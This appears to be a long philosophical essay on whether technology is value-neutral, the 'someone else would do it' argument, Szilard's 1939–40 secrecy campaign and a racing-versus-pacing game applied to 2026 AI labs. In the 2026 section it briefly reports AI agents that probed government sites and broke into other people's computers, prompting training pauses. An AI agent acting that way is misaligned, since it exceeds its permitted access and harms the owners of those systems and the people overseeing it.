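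*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, argues that the knowledge needed to design nuclear weapons can be lost. People who think these weapons are here to stay often assume that it can't. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed weapons designers at the American laboratories and concluded that much of their skill was tacit, meaning that they had learned it by practice, from older colleagues, and could not fully write it down. For instance, they had to judge whether a computer model that left out some of the physics was good enough to trust. If a whole generation of designers retired without training successors, later physicists would have to reinvent much of the craft.

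Britain's experience gives this some support. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, which took little more than two years to build a bomb, but Britain needed more than five years to get from its 1947 decision to build one to its first test. Some of the difference was the time it took to produce plutonium. A clearer example came to light after MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the nuclear weapons agency had forgotten how to make a material for one of its warheads, because it had kept few records in the 1980s and almost all the experts had left. The agency took years to make the material again.

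An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s suggests that such a loss has limits. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. In about three years they produced a design that experts thought would work, though they never had to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed only that starting again would be slow and difficult, not that the loss would be permanent. The knowledge also takes decades to lose, and the laboratories now look after old warheads partly to preserve it.

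Von Neumann did not want to rely on bans. He would have preferred states to give up war, but he doubted that they would, and the only safeguard he could find was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". This fits badly with his claim that the crisis did not arise from human error. If safety depends on many correct decisions, one person's wrong decision could cause the disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm. Von Neumann's premises may explain why such crises occur, but they can't explain how each one ends. The system and the rivalry behind it had put the world in danger, but the outcome that night depended a good deal on Petrov.

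### Whether an artefact can contain values

Von Neumann's remark that technology is indifferent to purpose is a version of what philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis, the view that technological artefacts contain no values and only their uses can be good or bad. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes a typical statement of it by the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that satellite navigation "was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas". The thesis is about artefacts such as bombs and bridges and does not address whether the research behind them is neutral.

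The philosopher Joseph Pitt made the fullest case for the view that technology is value-neutral in 2014. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs his argument from two premises: if artefacts contain values in any interesting sense, somebody must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts, and nobody can. Pitt concludes that artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in the trivial sense that their designers, like everyone else, make decisions based on values.

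Pitt's main example was the parkway bridges of Long Island. Winner (1980) had written in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that the planner Robert Moses built them too low for buses to keep poor and black people away from the beaches. Historians have since disputed this account. Pitt replied that even if Moses had racist intentions, they were in his mind. He asked where the value is in a drawing that contains measurements, or in a bridge made of stone and other materials, and how much that value weighs.

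Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, discuss Pitt's argument that if artefacts had values, they would have too many. Many people make decisions about a fighter jet, and others admire it for its speed or hate it as an instrument of war. Pitt argues that choosing any one of these values as the jet's own would be arbitrary. Costa and Andrade object that Pitt promised not to win by definition, but defined a value as an endorsement that motivates people to act, and a bridge can't endorse anything.

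Miller rejects both premises. He objects to the claim that values must be identifiable on the grounds that something can exist without anyone being able to detect it. A blind woman may admire excellence in archery without being able to recognise a good archer. Designers' values are often effective because few people notice them. For example, a city can stop homeless people from sleeping on its benches by putting high bars between the seats, without passing a law against it.

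Miller answers the claim that nobody can identify values in artefacts by pointing to design documents that state them openly and to objects such as danger signs. He also proposes a test, under which an artefact embodies a value if its function involves that value, certain physical features are needed to perform the function well, and nothing else could reasonably justify those features. He responds to the charge that this is trivial by arguing that artefacts last. Moses's bridges stayed low even though attitudes to race in America changed greatly after he built them.

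Heyndels agrees that Pitt is wrong but thinks that most of these objections fail. The blind woman might well recognise a good archer by other means, such as the steadiness of the draw. Even if she couldn't, Pitt's argument requires only that somebody can identify the value, not that everybody can. Hidden values don't refute him either, because they can still be found. A defender of neutrality can say that the danger sign's paint and metal could carry any message, and that people supply the meaning.

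Heyndels's own objection is that an artefact is more than a physical object. A hammer's measurements don't show whether it is a good hammer unless one also knows what hammers are for. Researchers can discover what things are for. Historians study designers' intentions, and sociologists study effects that nobody intended, such as those of a camera that tracks white faces but not black ones. If evidence shows that an artefact's function is cruel or protective, it also shows the artefact's value. Functions can change, as dynamite's did when armies began using it to kill people.

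This answers Pitt better than Miller does, but it also narrows the disagreement. Heyndels says that the values in artefacts come from what people intend or culpably overlook, and Pitt could accept most of that. They still disagree about whether a maker can excuse himself by saying he only made the thing. Pitt worried that people who see values in machines will blame their own actions on the machines. Miller answers that arms dealers also avoid blame by claiming that technology is neutral, and quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who admitted to exploiting the technician's "often blind devotion to his task".

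### A knife, a dike, a warhead and an AI model

Miller's test gives a clear answer for simple tools. A kitchen knife is sharp because cooks need to cut food, so its edge does not embody violence, even though a murderer could use it. A sea dike does embody safety under the test, because its height and thickness have no other serious justification. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, whom Miller discusses, observe that the dike's function, protection from floods, can hardly be told apart from the value of safety.

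Miller does not apply the test to a nuclear warhead, but that is an obvious extension. Engineers make a warhead small enough for a missile, powerful enough to destroy a city or a buried command post, and able to explode at a chosen height. Only the ability to destroy distant targets could justify this combination. Between 1961 and 1973, the United States tried to dig craters and release natural gas with nuclear explosions, but neither use requires a missile warhead. The warhead is therefore not neutral, but the test doesn't settle which value it embodies. A government needs the same features whether it wants to deter an attack or launch one, and most of the scientists Gusterson met at Livermore believed they were making wars less likely.

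A general-purpose AI model, such as the kind behind chatbots, consists mainly of a huge set of numbers that developers adjust by training the model on text and other data. Most of its abilities serve so many purposes that, on Miller's test, the model resembles the knife. But developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and that training has little justification apart from the developers' views about harm, so in this respect the model resembles the dike. A model may also treat some groups of people worse than others even though nobody intended this. Heyndels's account covers that case more easily because it allows for unintended functions.

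Miller offers his test as a sufficient condition for embodying values, so an artefact that fails it may still embody them. The result is also weak evidence of how dangerous an artefact is. A dike that embodies safety may encourage people to build houses below sea level, and a model with no particular purpose might do more damage than a weapon.

Miller thinks the answer also affects how engineers should decide what to build. If death camps are neutral, he argues, engineers must weigh their possible good uses against the bad, whereas if the camps are evil in themselves, nobody may build them even in an emergency. But someone who believes in neutrality need not claim that the camps had a good use. He can say that engineers had reason enough to refuse because everyone could foresee what the camps were for.

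### How decent people reach bad outcomes

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, examines the effects of artefacts rather than whether they contain values. He takes neutrality to mean that an invention can do more harm than good only if its users have vicious preferences or act out of ignorance. This is a generous version of the thesis. Even the Nazi gas chambers might count as neutral under it, since only people with vicious preferences would have built them.

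In Morrow's model, an invention reduces the money, time or effort needed to do something. His example is a theatre lover who lives three hours from New York. Suppose she values a Broadway show at 10 and a local show at 6, and each hour of travel takes 1 off that value. The round trip takes six hours, so Broadway is worth 4 to her, less than the local show, and she doesn't go. If a fast train cuts the round trip to two hours, Broadway is worth 8 and she goes. She acts differently even though her preferences are the same and the train has not forced her to do anything.

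The same thing can happen to a whole group with worse results, as in Morrow's example of fishing. Suppose ten boats share a fishery, and an extra ton of fish sells for $10 but costs $12 to catch, so nobody catches it. Better equipment then cuts the cost to $2. Each extra ton reduces the value of later catches by $30, a loss of $3 for each boat. A skipper who catches an extra ton earns $8 and loses $3, so he gains $5 whatever the others do. But if all ten skippers do this, each earns $8 and loses $30, which leaves him $22 worse off, although none of them wanted to ruin the fishery.

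Morrow counts nuclear arsenals among these problems, because each great power had reasons to arm, but arming left all of them in greater danger. He also thinks that inventions can harm people by making quick rewards easy to get, as television did when it drew them away from activities they would have valued more in the long run.

One could object that overfishing is itself a vice, which would put the fault with the skippers. Morrow replies that morality doesn't require people to sacrifice their own interests when nobody else will and the sacrifice would achieve almost nothing. And if ordinary selfishness does count as a vice, technology is neutral only in a world where nobody is selfish. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher accepts part of this but thinks that a skipper who understands what is happening to the fishery deserves some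 blame. He also notes that inventions can encourage good behaviour, for example when cheap monitoring makes it easier to enforce a fishing quota.

Danaher's criticism affects how much blame the skippers deserve, but not the explanation of why the fish disappeared. Replacing the skippers with ten equally decent ones would change nothing, while taking away the new equipment or enforcing a quota would save the fishery. Morrow thus gives a step-by-step account, which von Neumann lacked, of how a technique that is neutral in purpose can have harmful effects. He does not conclude that society should control inventors, because long-term effects are very hard to predict and engineers who feared punishment for other people's misuse might stop inventing.

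### The bomb and its chain of command

Winner also looked at effects that nobody planned, such as the harm a new harvesting machine did to small tomato growers in California. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which harvested tomatoes in a single pass. It cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it profitably, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Californians could have designed or distributed the machine differently, but Winner asked whether some technologies leave no such choice.

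Winner's clearest case is the atom bomb, which he called "an inherently political artifact". Because it is so lethal, he argued, its owners have to keep it under a centralised and strictly hierarchical chain of command, whatever kind of government they have. He distinguished this claim, that a technology requires a certain social arrangement, from the weaker claim that it is compatible with one. He also distinguished arrangements inside a technical system from those in the society around it. The people who handle the bomb have to obey orders, and a democracy has to stop that obedience from spreading to the rest of public life.

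History partly supports him. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had very different governments, and all of them placed their bombs under tight central control. But the control was looser than "requires" suggests. President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. American bombs had no coded locks until the 1960s, and British submarine crews can reportedly still launch their missiles without a code from London. Arsenals can therefore exist without rigid control, at least for a time. Rigid control becomes necessary because the bomb is so powerful and nearly every government wants to prevent accidents and unauthorised use.

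### Ellul's autonomous technique

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went much further than Winner. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he used the word "technique" for all the rational methods by which people pursue efficiency, in offices and schools as well as factories. He argued that technique had become autonomous, so that morality, politics and economics no longer governed it. In his view, people who compare two methods will adopt the more efficient one, and this is not a real choice. He thought people would sooner or later use every available technique, without regard to good or evil, and gave the atomic bomb as an example.

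Oberdiek (1990), in *Technology*, objects that because this approach seems to explain so much, "it explains nothing", and that it "anthropomorphizes technology". Someone who says that technique demanded the bomb, for example, treats technique as a person with wishes and hides the people who asked for the bomb and paid for it. And if technique explains why governments built hydrogen bombs, it should also explain why the United States gave up biological weapons. A follower of Ellul could reply that germs were an inefficient weapon. But if he decides which method was efficient only after he knows which one people chose, no event could count against his theory.

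Ellul gave a partial answer to this in his foreword to the 1964 American edition. He wrote that events would follow the course he described if people gave up their responsibility for values, which implies that they could do otherwise. On this reading, the claim that technology is autonomous describes people who have stopped asking any question except what works. Winner describes the same habit without treating technology as a person. He writes that in societies that depend on large technical systems, people can dismiss almost any appeal to liberty or justice by answering that it is no way to run a railroad. Historians can check this version of the claim by looking at what officials and engineers said when somebody raised a moral objection, and whether the objection changed what they did.

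Oberdiek also rejects the value-neutrality thesis, because its defenders overlook how technologies embody the values of particular people, institutions or classes. He observes that both views conveniently relieve scientists and engineers of responsibility. If technology follows its own laws, its makers can't be responsible for it, and if only its use is good or bad, the users are responsible.

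## The argument that someone else would have done it

On 31 October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi about the hydrogen bomb: "If the development is possible, it is out of our powers to prevent it." He added that scientists could delay it only by some years. A month earlier, a panel that included Fermi had advised the government against building the bomb. Galison and Bernstein report that Teller called moral opposition to it "a fallacy", and that he thought other countries could develop the atomic and hydrogen bombs at about the same time.

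People who work on dangerous technology often reason in a similar way. The replaceability argument is the argument that taking part in harmful work makes no difference because someone else would do it anyway. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If I refuse to work on this, other people will make it.
2. They will make it about as soon, and it will do as much harm.
3. So my refusal would change nothing that matters.
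4. Taking part in harmful work is not wrong if refusing would change nothing that matters.
5. So it is not wrong for me to take part.

The fourth line is a moral claim. The first three are factual claims, which people tend to treat as one. A technology that is certain to arrive eventually can still be delayed, and Teller admitted in his letter that scientists could cause a delay. Arthur Compton, explaining the panel's advice, had suggested reconsidering the bomb in ten years, when there might be an international government able to make it safe or unnecessary. A delay of some years was much of what the panel wanted. Teller's real disagreement was about how to use the time. He thought international control would be more stable if people knew how dangerous the weapon was, and that could be true whether or not the bomb was inevitable.

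A scientist's refusal to work on a project might have an effect even if the project would finish on time without her. The product might be less safe without her work, or colleagues might follow her out. One technician's refusal may change nothing, even in a project that would collapse if all the technicians refused.

Confidence that a technology will come is also a poor guide to when it will arrive. In October 1945, Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, told his staff that someday somebody must find out whether the Super, as the hydrogen bomb was then known, was feasible, but that it "couldn't happen in our time in any event". The United States tested a hydrogen bomb seven years later.

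### How often discoveries have a second discoverer

The best general evidence that someone else would have done it comes from discoveries that several people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases. Another sociologist, Robert Merton, proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. One of his examples, given in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Other scientists made them again after his death.

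Merton (1963) was more careful about inevitability than people who cite him tend to be. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. If fewer people work on it, he warned, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He also thought it takes many lesser scientists to make all the discoveries one genius would have made. On that view, the work still gets done without the genius, but probably more slowly.

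Lists of famous cases show that independent discovery happens, but not how often. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects attempts to measure its frequency. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2 percent said it had already happened with their current project. Clancy estimates from this that somebody else got the result first in about 2.5 percent of projects. A study of structural biologists, who register each protein's shape before publishing it, found that 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

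Suppose an abandoned idea has a 2 to 3 percent chance each year that someone else will publish it. After twenty years, the chance that nobody has published it is still 54 to 67 percent. For most research, then, a scientist who says that someone else would have done it is probably wrong.

But dangerous technologies are seldom like most research. Clancy finds that scientists crowd around problems they expect to matter. If a discovery has a 10 percent chance of being made each year, to use his illustration, the chance that nobody will make it within twenty years is only 12 percent. Fission belongs with these problems, because physicists saw its importance within weeks. The argument that someone else would have done it is therefore strongest for obviously important discoveries, whose dangers people are also most likely to foresee.

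Discovering a principle is also much easier than making a weapon. Physicists in several countries understood by 1940 that a nuclear reactor might work, but only the United States had built a bomb by 1945. So evidence about independent discovery can't show that another government would have paid for a bomb.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard spent much of 1939 and 1940 asking other physicists not to publish dangerous results. According to the historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he had proposed as early as 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show such results only to one another. The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. In January 1939, after the discovery of fission, Szilard approached Fermi at Columbia University, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative,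 but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean acting as though one would happen.

A chain reaction was possible only if a uranium nucleus freed enough neutrons when it split. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the work in Paris, that he might later cable to ask for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own experiments and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published the finding that fission frees neutrons.

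The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to a journal the day after German troops entered what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait.

At the end of March Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts instead. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed to support the plan in Britain, and so did a competing group in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret but agreed anyway.

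Joliot refused. He believed in the open exchange of results, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They expected to need the credit for being first to raise money for nuclear power. They also could not believe everybody would keep to the pact, and they had seen a news report that wrongly suggested the Washington group had already announced the crucial result. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account, attributes the refusal to a letter printed in an American journal before everyone had joined the agreement. Either way, Joliot thought Americans were already publishing. George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, then decided secrecy was hopeless, and the American papers appeared too.

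The French published partly because they expected others to, and the Americans published because the French had. Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were doing this kind of experiment, though both groups believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question. Both had overestimated how replaceable they were, and by publishing because of that belief, each made the other replaceable.

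Publication had effects within weeks. On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. The publication may also have prompted Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences.

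Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld a paper of his own on how to build a reactor. Then Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so it could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but Pegram eventually took Szilard's side. Later that year, German scientists measured carbon's absorption themselves and wrongly concluded that it was too high. They turned to deuterium instead and never obtained enough. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that pointed the way to plutonium.

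In June two Berkeley physicists published a closely related result without seeing its connection to fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun asking journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything published on fission in the United States, without government help. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the arrangement six months earlier.

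Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. That caution is warranted, because the German project had other troubles, including the army's loss of interest in 1942. But the case shows that someone else does not always make the same discovery at about the same time, since the Germans looked for this one within months and got it wrong.

However, Szilard was trying to keep results from Germany, not to stop the bomb, and he shared them with people who went on to build it. His success affected who got the bomb first, but it is weak evidence about whether scientists could have prevented it. Secrecy also had a downside. After the war the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists decided not to print speculation about the hydrogen bomb, for fear of encouraging the Soviet Union, and a critic complained in 1950 that this had blocked democratic debate.

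### George and the keener rival

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case in which someone else really would do the work, as the argument claims. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* reprints it. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and because his wife has to work, their small children are suffering. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George says he is opposed to it, but the older man replies that the work will go on without him, and that the post would go to someone without such scruples who would pursue the research more zealously.

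This is stronger than the ordinary replaceability argument, because George would slow the research down by joining. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce, seem to have to tell him to take the job. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Williams traced this conclusion to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He thought this idea overlooked the rival, who acts on his own intentions. If George refuses and the rival develops a weapon, George has given him an opportunity but has not made him do anything.

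Williams also objected to what the utilitarian asks of George. People build their lives around commitments, and one of Williams's examples was a commitment to abolishing chemical and biological warfare. If George must give up his commitment whenever someone with worse aims would do the work instead, then what he does with his life depends on other people's projects. Williams thought this attacked George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and the convictions that person most identifies with.

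A utilitarian can reply that George is putting his own conscience ahead of the people the weapons will kill, and that his refusal does nothing for them. Williams took this objection seriously. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself. If he refuses, a soldier will shoot them all. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. George's case differs because the good he would do by taking the job is small and uncertain. Real applicants are not told how zealous the next candidate is, and those who want the job have a motive to imagine somebody worse.

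The older chemist's advice still has some merit, because a person who refuses for good reasons may leave the work to people who check it less carefully. Early in 1946 the physicist Philip Morrison pleaded with Robert Serber, a former Los Alamos theorist, to attend a conference on the Super, because without critics like him only enthusiasts would be there. He sent similar pleas to Oppenheimer and Bethe. Serber went, but Oppenheimer, Bethe and Fermi did not, and the conference reported that a bomb of Teller's design was likely to work. The 1950 calculations suggested that it wouldn't.

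The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, concedes that the argument is very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences. He first distinguishes it from similar arguments, including the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter, which he answers with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred baked beans, and each bandit takes one plateful. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. They leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), since nobody can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that harms too small to notice still count as fractions of the total, so each bandit has in effect stolen one lunch.

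This counts against an engineer who says that he only designed one valve, but not against the claim that someone else would take his place. If another bandit is ready to replace each one who stays at home, the villagers still lose their lunch.

Someone who cares only about consequences can still doubt that replacements are so readily available. Kagan (2011) discusses harms that many people cause together though no single person seems to make a difference, and argues that some individual act must make one. Suppose that every tenth engineer to leave a weapons project delays it by thirty days, and the other departures change nothing. An engineer who doesn't know how many have already left should count her departure as an average delay of three days. It would cause no delay if recruiters immediately filled every vacancy with someone just as good, but few projects that need rare skills can hire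 that way.

Other objections don't depend on consequences. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes on Glover, points out that failing to do one's part can be unfair even if it makes no difference to the result. If replaceability were a complete excuse, a hired killer could use it whenever his employer had a second killer on call. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that the fourth line of the argument is false as a general rule. A weaker version may be true, in which replaceability reduces the good a person can do by refusing, and therefore how much they should sacrifice to refuse.

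### Two laboratories

The argument is harder to dismiss when the other developer is a competitor who will gain by going ahead. For example, two laboratories might be developing the same dangerous technology. Each can either pace itself, taking time over safety, or race. The points in the table are invented and represent how well a laboratory does overall.

| | The other laboratory paces | The other laboratory races |
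|---|---|---|
| **This laboratory paces** | 3 | 1 |
| **This laboratory races** | 4 | 2 |

If the other laboratory paces, a laboratory gets 4 points by racing and 3 by pacing. If the other races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is better by one point in either case, so both race and get 2 points each, although both would have got 3 if they had paced. Replacing the directors would make no difference, so the first half of the substitution test favours a structural explanation.

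This assumes that the directors mainly care about their own laboratories. A director who valued the rival's points as highly as her own would pace, because pacing raises the two laboratories' combined total by one point whatever the rival does. She would also pace if she gave the rival's points more than half the weight of her own. So character can matter even here, but investors would be unlikely to keep such a director for long.

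Now suppose that a lone racer gets 2.5 points instead of 4, perhaps because regulators fine it or customers avoid it. If the other laboratory paces, a laboratory now gets 3 points for pacing and 2.5 for racing. If the other races, it still does better by racing, which brings 2 points instead of 1. Mutual pacing is now stable because neither laboratory gains by leaving it, but mutual racing is stable too.

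The result then depends on what each director expects of the other. If she thinks the other will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) to her on average, and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Pacing is worth more only when *p* is above two-thirds. A director who trusts her rival less than that will race, so the rival's reputation for keeping promises matters a good deal. In this case different directors could produce a different outcome, so an explanation based on character or decisions might be correct.

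Protecting the side that paces alone also helps. If that side got 1.5 points instead of 1, a director would need to be only a little over 50 percent confident that the rival would pace. Adding competitors makes things worse. If five rivals are each 90 percent likely to pace, independently of one another, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent.

Joliot's choice in 1939 resembles the second version of the game. He might have held back if he had believed everyone else would, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American would have been more convincing than a cable from two refugees. But nobody knows the real numbers in any such rivalry, and someone who wants to race has a reason to describe it as the first version.

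### How competition selects technologies

Over longer periods, competition can also determine which technologies survive. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), calls this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Some of the many techniques and ways of organising that people invent make a group richer or stronger in war. Groups that adopt them conquer or outgrow the others, or the others copy them to avoid this. In time the powerful techniques spread, even if most people would have preferred to live without them. Unlike Ellul's account, Dafoe's doesn't need to assume that technology has aims of its own or that people have stopped thinking about values.

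Japan's experience with guns fits this account, since its restraint lasted as long as no stronger rival was close by. From the seventeenth century its rulers restricted gun-making, and during some two hundred years of peace and near isolation they had little need for better weapons. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy.

Dafoe claims that the mechanism works best for large groups over long periods and where competition is intense. It therefore helps predict that somebody will eventually adopt a powerful technique, but is much less useful for predicting whether that will take five years or fifty. It also applies only to techniques that give an advantage, so historians can test it only if they judge the advantage separately from what people chose. The same is true of Ellul's theory. Groups can also agree to limit the competition, as nuclear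 powers did when they stopped testing in the atmosphere.

### Calls to slow AI in 2026

AI companies have recently both made the replaceability argument and argued against it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

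The new condition is reasonable for each company in the first version of the game, where a laboratory that slows down alone gets the worst result and its rival gets the best. But if every company adopted it, only the leading one could ever have to pause, and then only when it was well ahead. In a close race nobody would pause, however dangerous the technology had become.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, two months after a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would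 do the same, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". In the game, evaluators whom rivals trust could make each company more confident that the others are pacing, but they would do little to reduce what a company gains by racing alone.

Others were less willing. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Trump rejected guardrails (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). But at the end of September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would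 face no legal penalty.

Companies also stopped some work after incidents involving their own AI agents, without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in late September. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

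These pauses count against the claim that competition prevents a laboratory from stopping alone. They are weaker evidence that a laboratory would stop for the public's sake, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers has selfish reasons to fix the problem. Google presented its Gemini 4 model on 30 September, a few days after OpenAI's announcement, so the prediction that competitors would carry on was correct. It is too early to say whether the pauses slowed the field as a whole.

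### Whether a structural explanation excuses anyone

Even if the first version of the game described a real rivalry correctly, and almost any director would have raced, the actual directors may still be to blame, like the drunk driver at the dangerous junction. Blame depends on what they did, what they knew and what else they could have done.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that blame is hard to assign in large organisations because many officials contribute to a policy in different ways. He called this the problem of many hands. Thompson thought two common solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each person by whether she contributed to the outcome and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. By these criteria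 replaceability is a poor excuse, because a scientist who did the work contributed to the outcome even if someone else would otherwise have done it.

Competition might excuse people if it forced them to do the work, but it rarely forces those with scarce skills and other offers. Rotblat could go back to academic physics, and Wiener kept his professorship. A junior employee with debts and a family, like George, has a better excuse than either of them would have had. A chief executive has a worse one if he could have proposed an agreement to a competitor and never tried.

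Teller did not use this argument to excuse himself. In July 1945, in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, he told Szilard that he had "no hope of clearing" his conscience and that no amount of protest would save their souls. He said he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. The letter is hard to reconcile with the idea that someone who can't prevent a weapon bears no responsibility for it, although Teller gave much the same hopelessness as a reason for doing nothing about Szilard's petition.

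In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), Feynman recalled that von Neumann took a more comfortable view. On walks in the canyons near Los Alamos, von Neumann told him that "you don't have to be responsible for the world that you're in". Feynman said that this gave him a "very powerful sense of social irresponsibility" and made him a happy man. He was telling the story some forty years later, and partly as a joke. The advice could be sensible for a young man who felt guilty about every misfortune on earth, since nobody can answer for all of them. But he and von Neumann were helping to build an atomic bomb, and so were helping to make the world they were in.

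The political philosopher Iris Marion Young takes structural explanations seriously without excusing everyone involved. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she distinguishes blame for a past wrong from responsibility for changing the arrangements that keep producing it. People who take part in such arrangements share this responsibility even if they have done nothing blameworthy, and they can meet it only by acting with others. How much each should do depends on factors such as their power and how much they benefit. On this account, the director in the first version of the game may not be to blame for racing once the rival has started, but she should still try to change the payoffs by supporting a law or an inspection scheme that would bind her own laboratory too.

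Critics of Young worry that nobody will feel a responsibility shared among thousands, and that people will stop blaming those who deserve it. Both can happen. Szilard's conduct in 1940 suggests how a person can take their share seriously. He withheld his own paper, which was the one step entirely within his power, and kept pressing other physicists until Breit, whom he had helped to convince, set up a committee that could do what no single author could. He also asked the government for a fund to pay young physicists who gave up publishing, because he had noticed that they lost more by holding back than he did.

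## Whether research can be neutral

When Szilard asked physicists to hold back results in 1939 and 1940, he wanted them to consider what governments might do with a discovery before they published it. Many scientists reject such requests on the ground that research is neutral. People who say this may be making any of three claims:

1. Scientists should judge evidence without regard to what they want to be true.
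2. Scientific findings serve all purposes equally well.
3. Researchers do not answer for what other people do with their findings.

A chemist who measures how quickly a nerve agent kills can be neutral in the sense that she records what happens whether or not she likes it. Her figures may still be far more useful to an army than to anyone else, and in that sense her research would not be neutral. Her honesty in the laboratory also doesn't settle whether she is partly to blame if the army uses her figures.

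### Honest findings that favour one side

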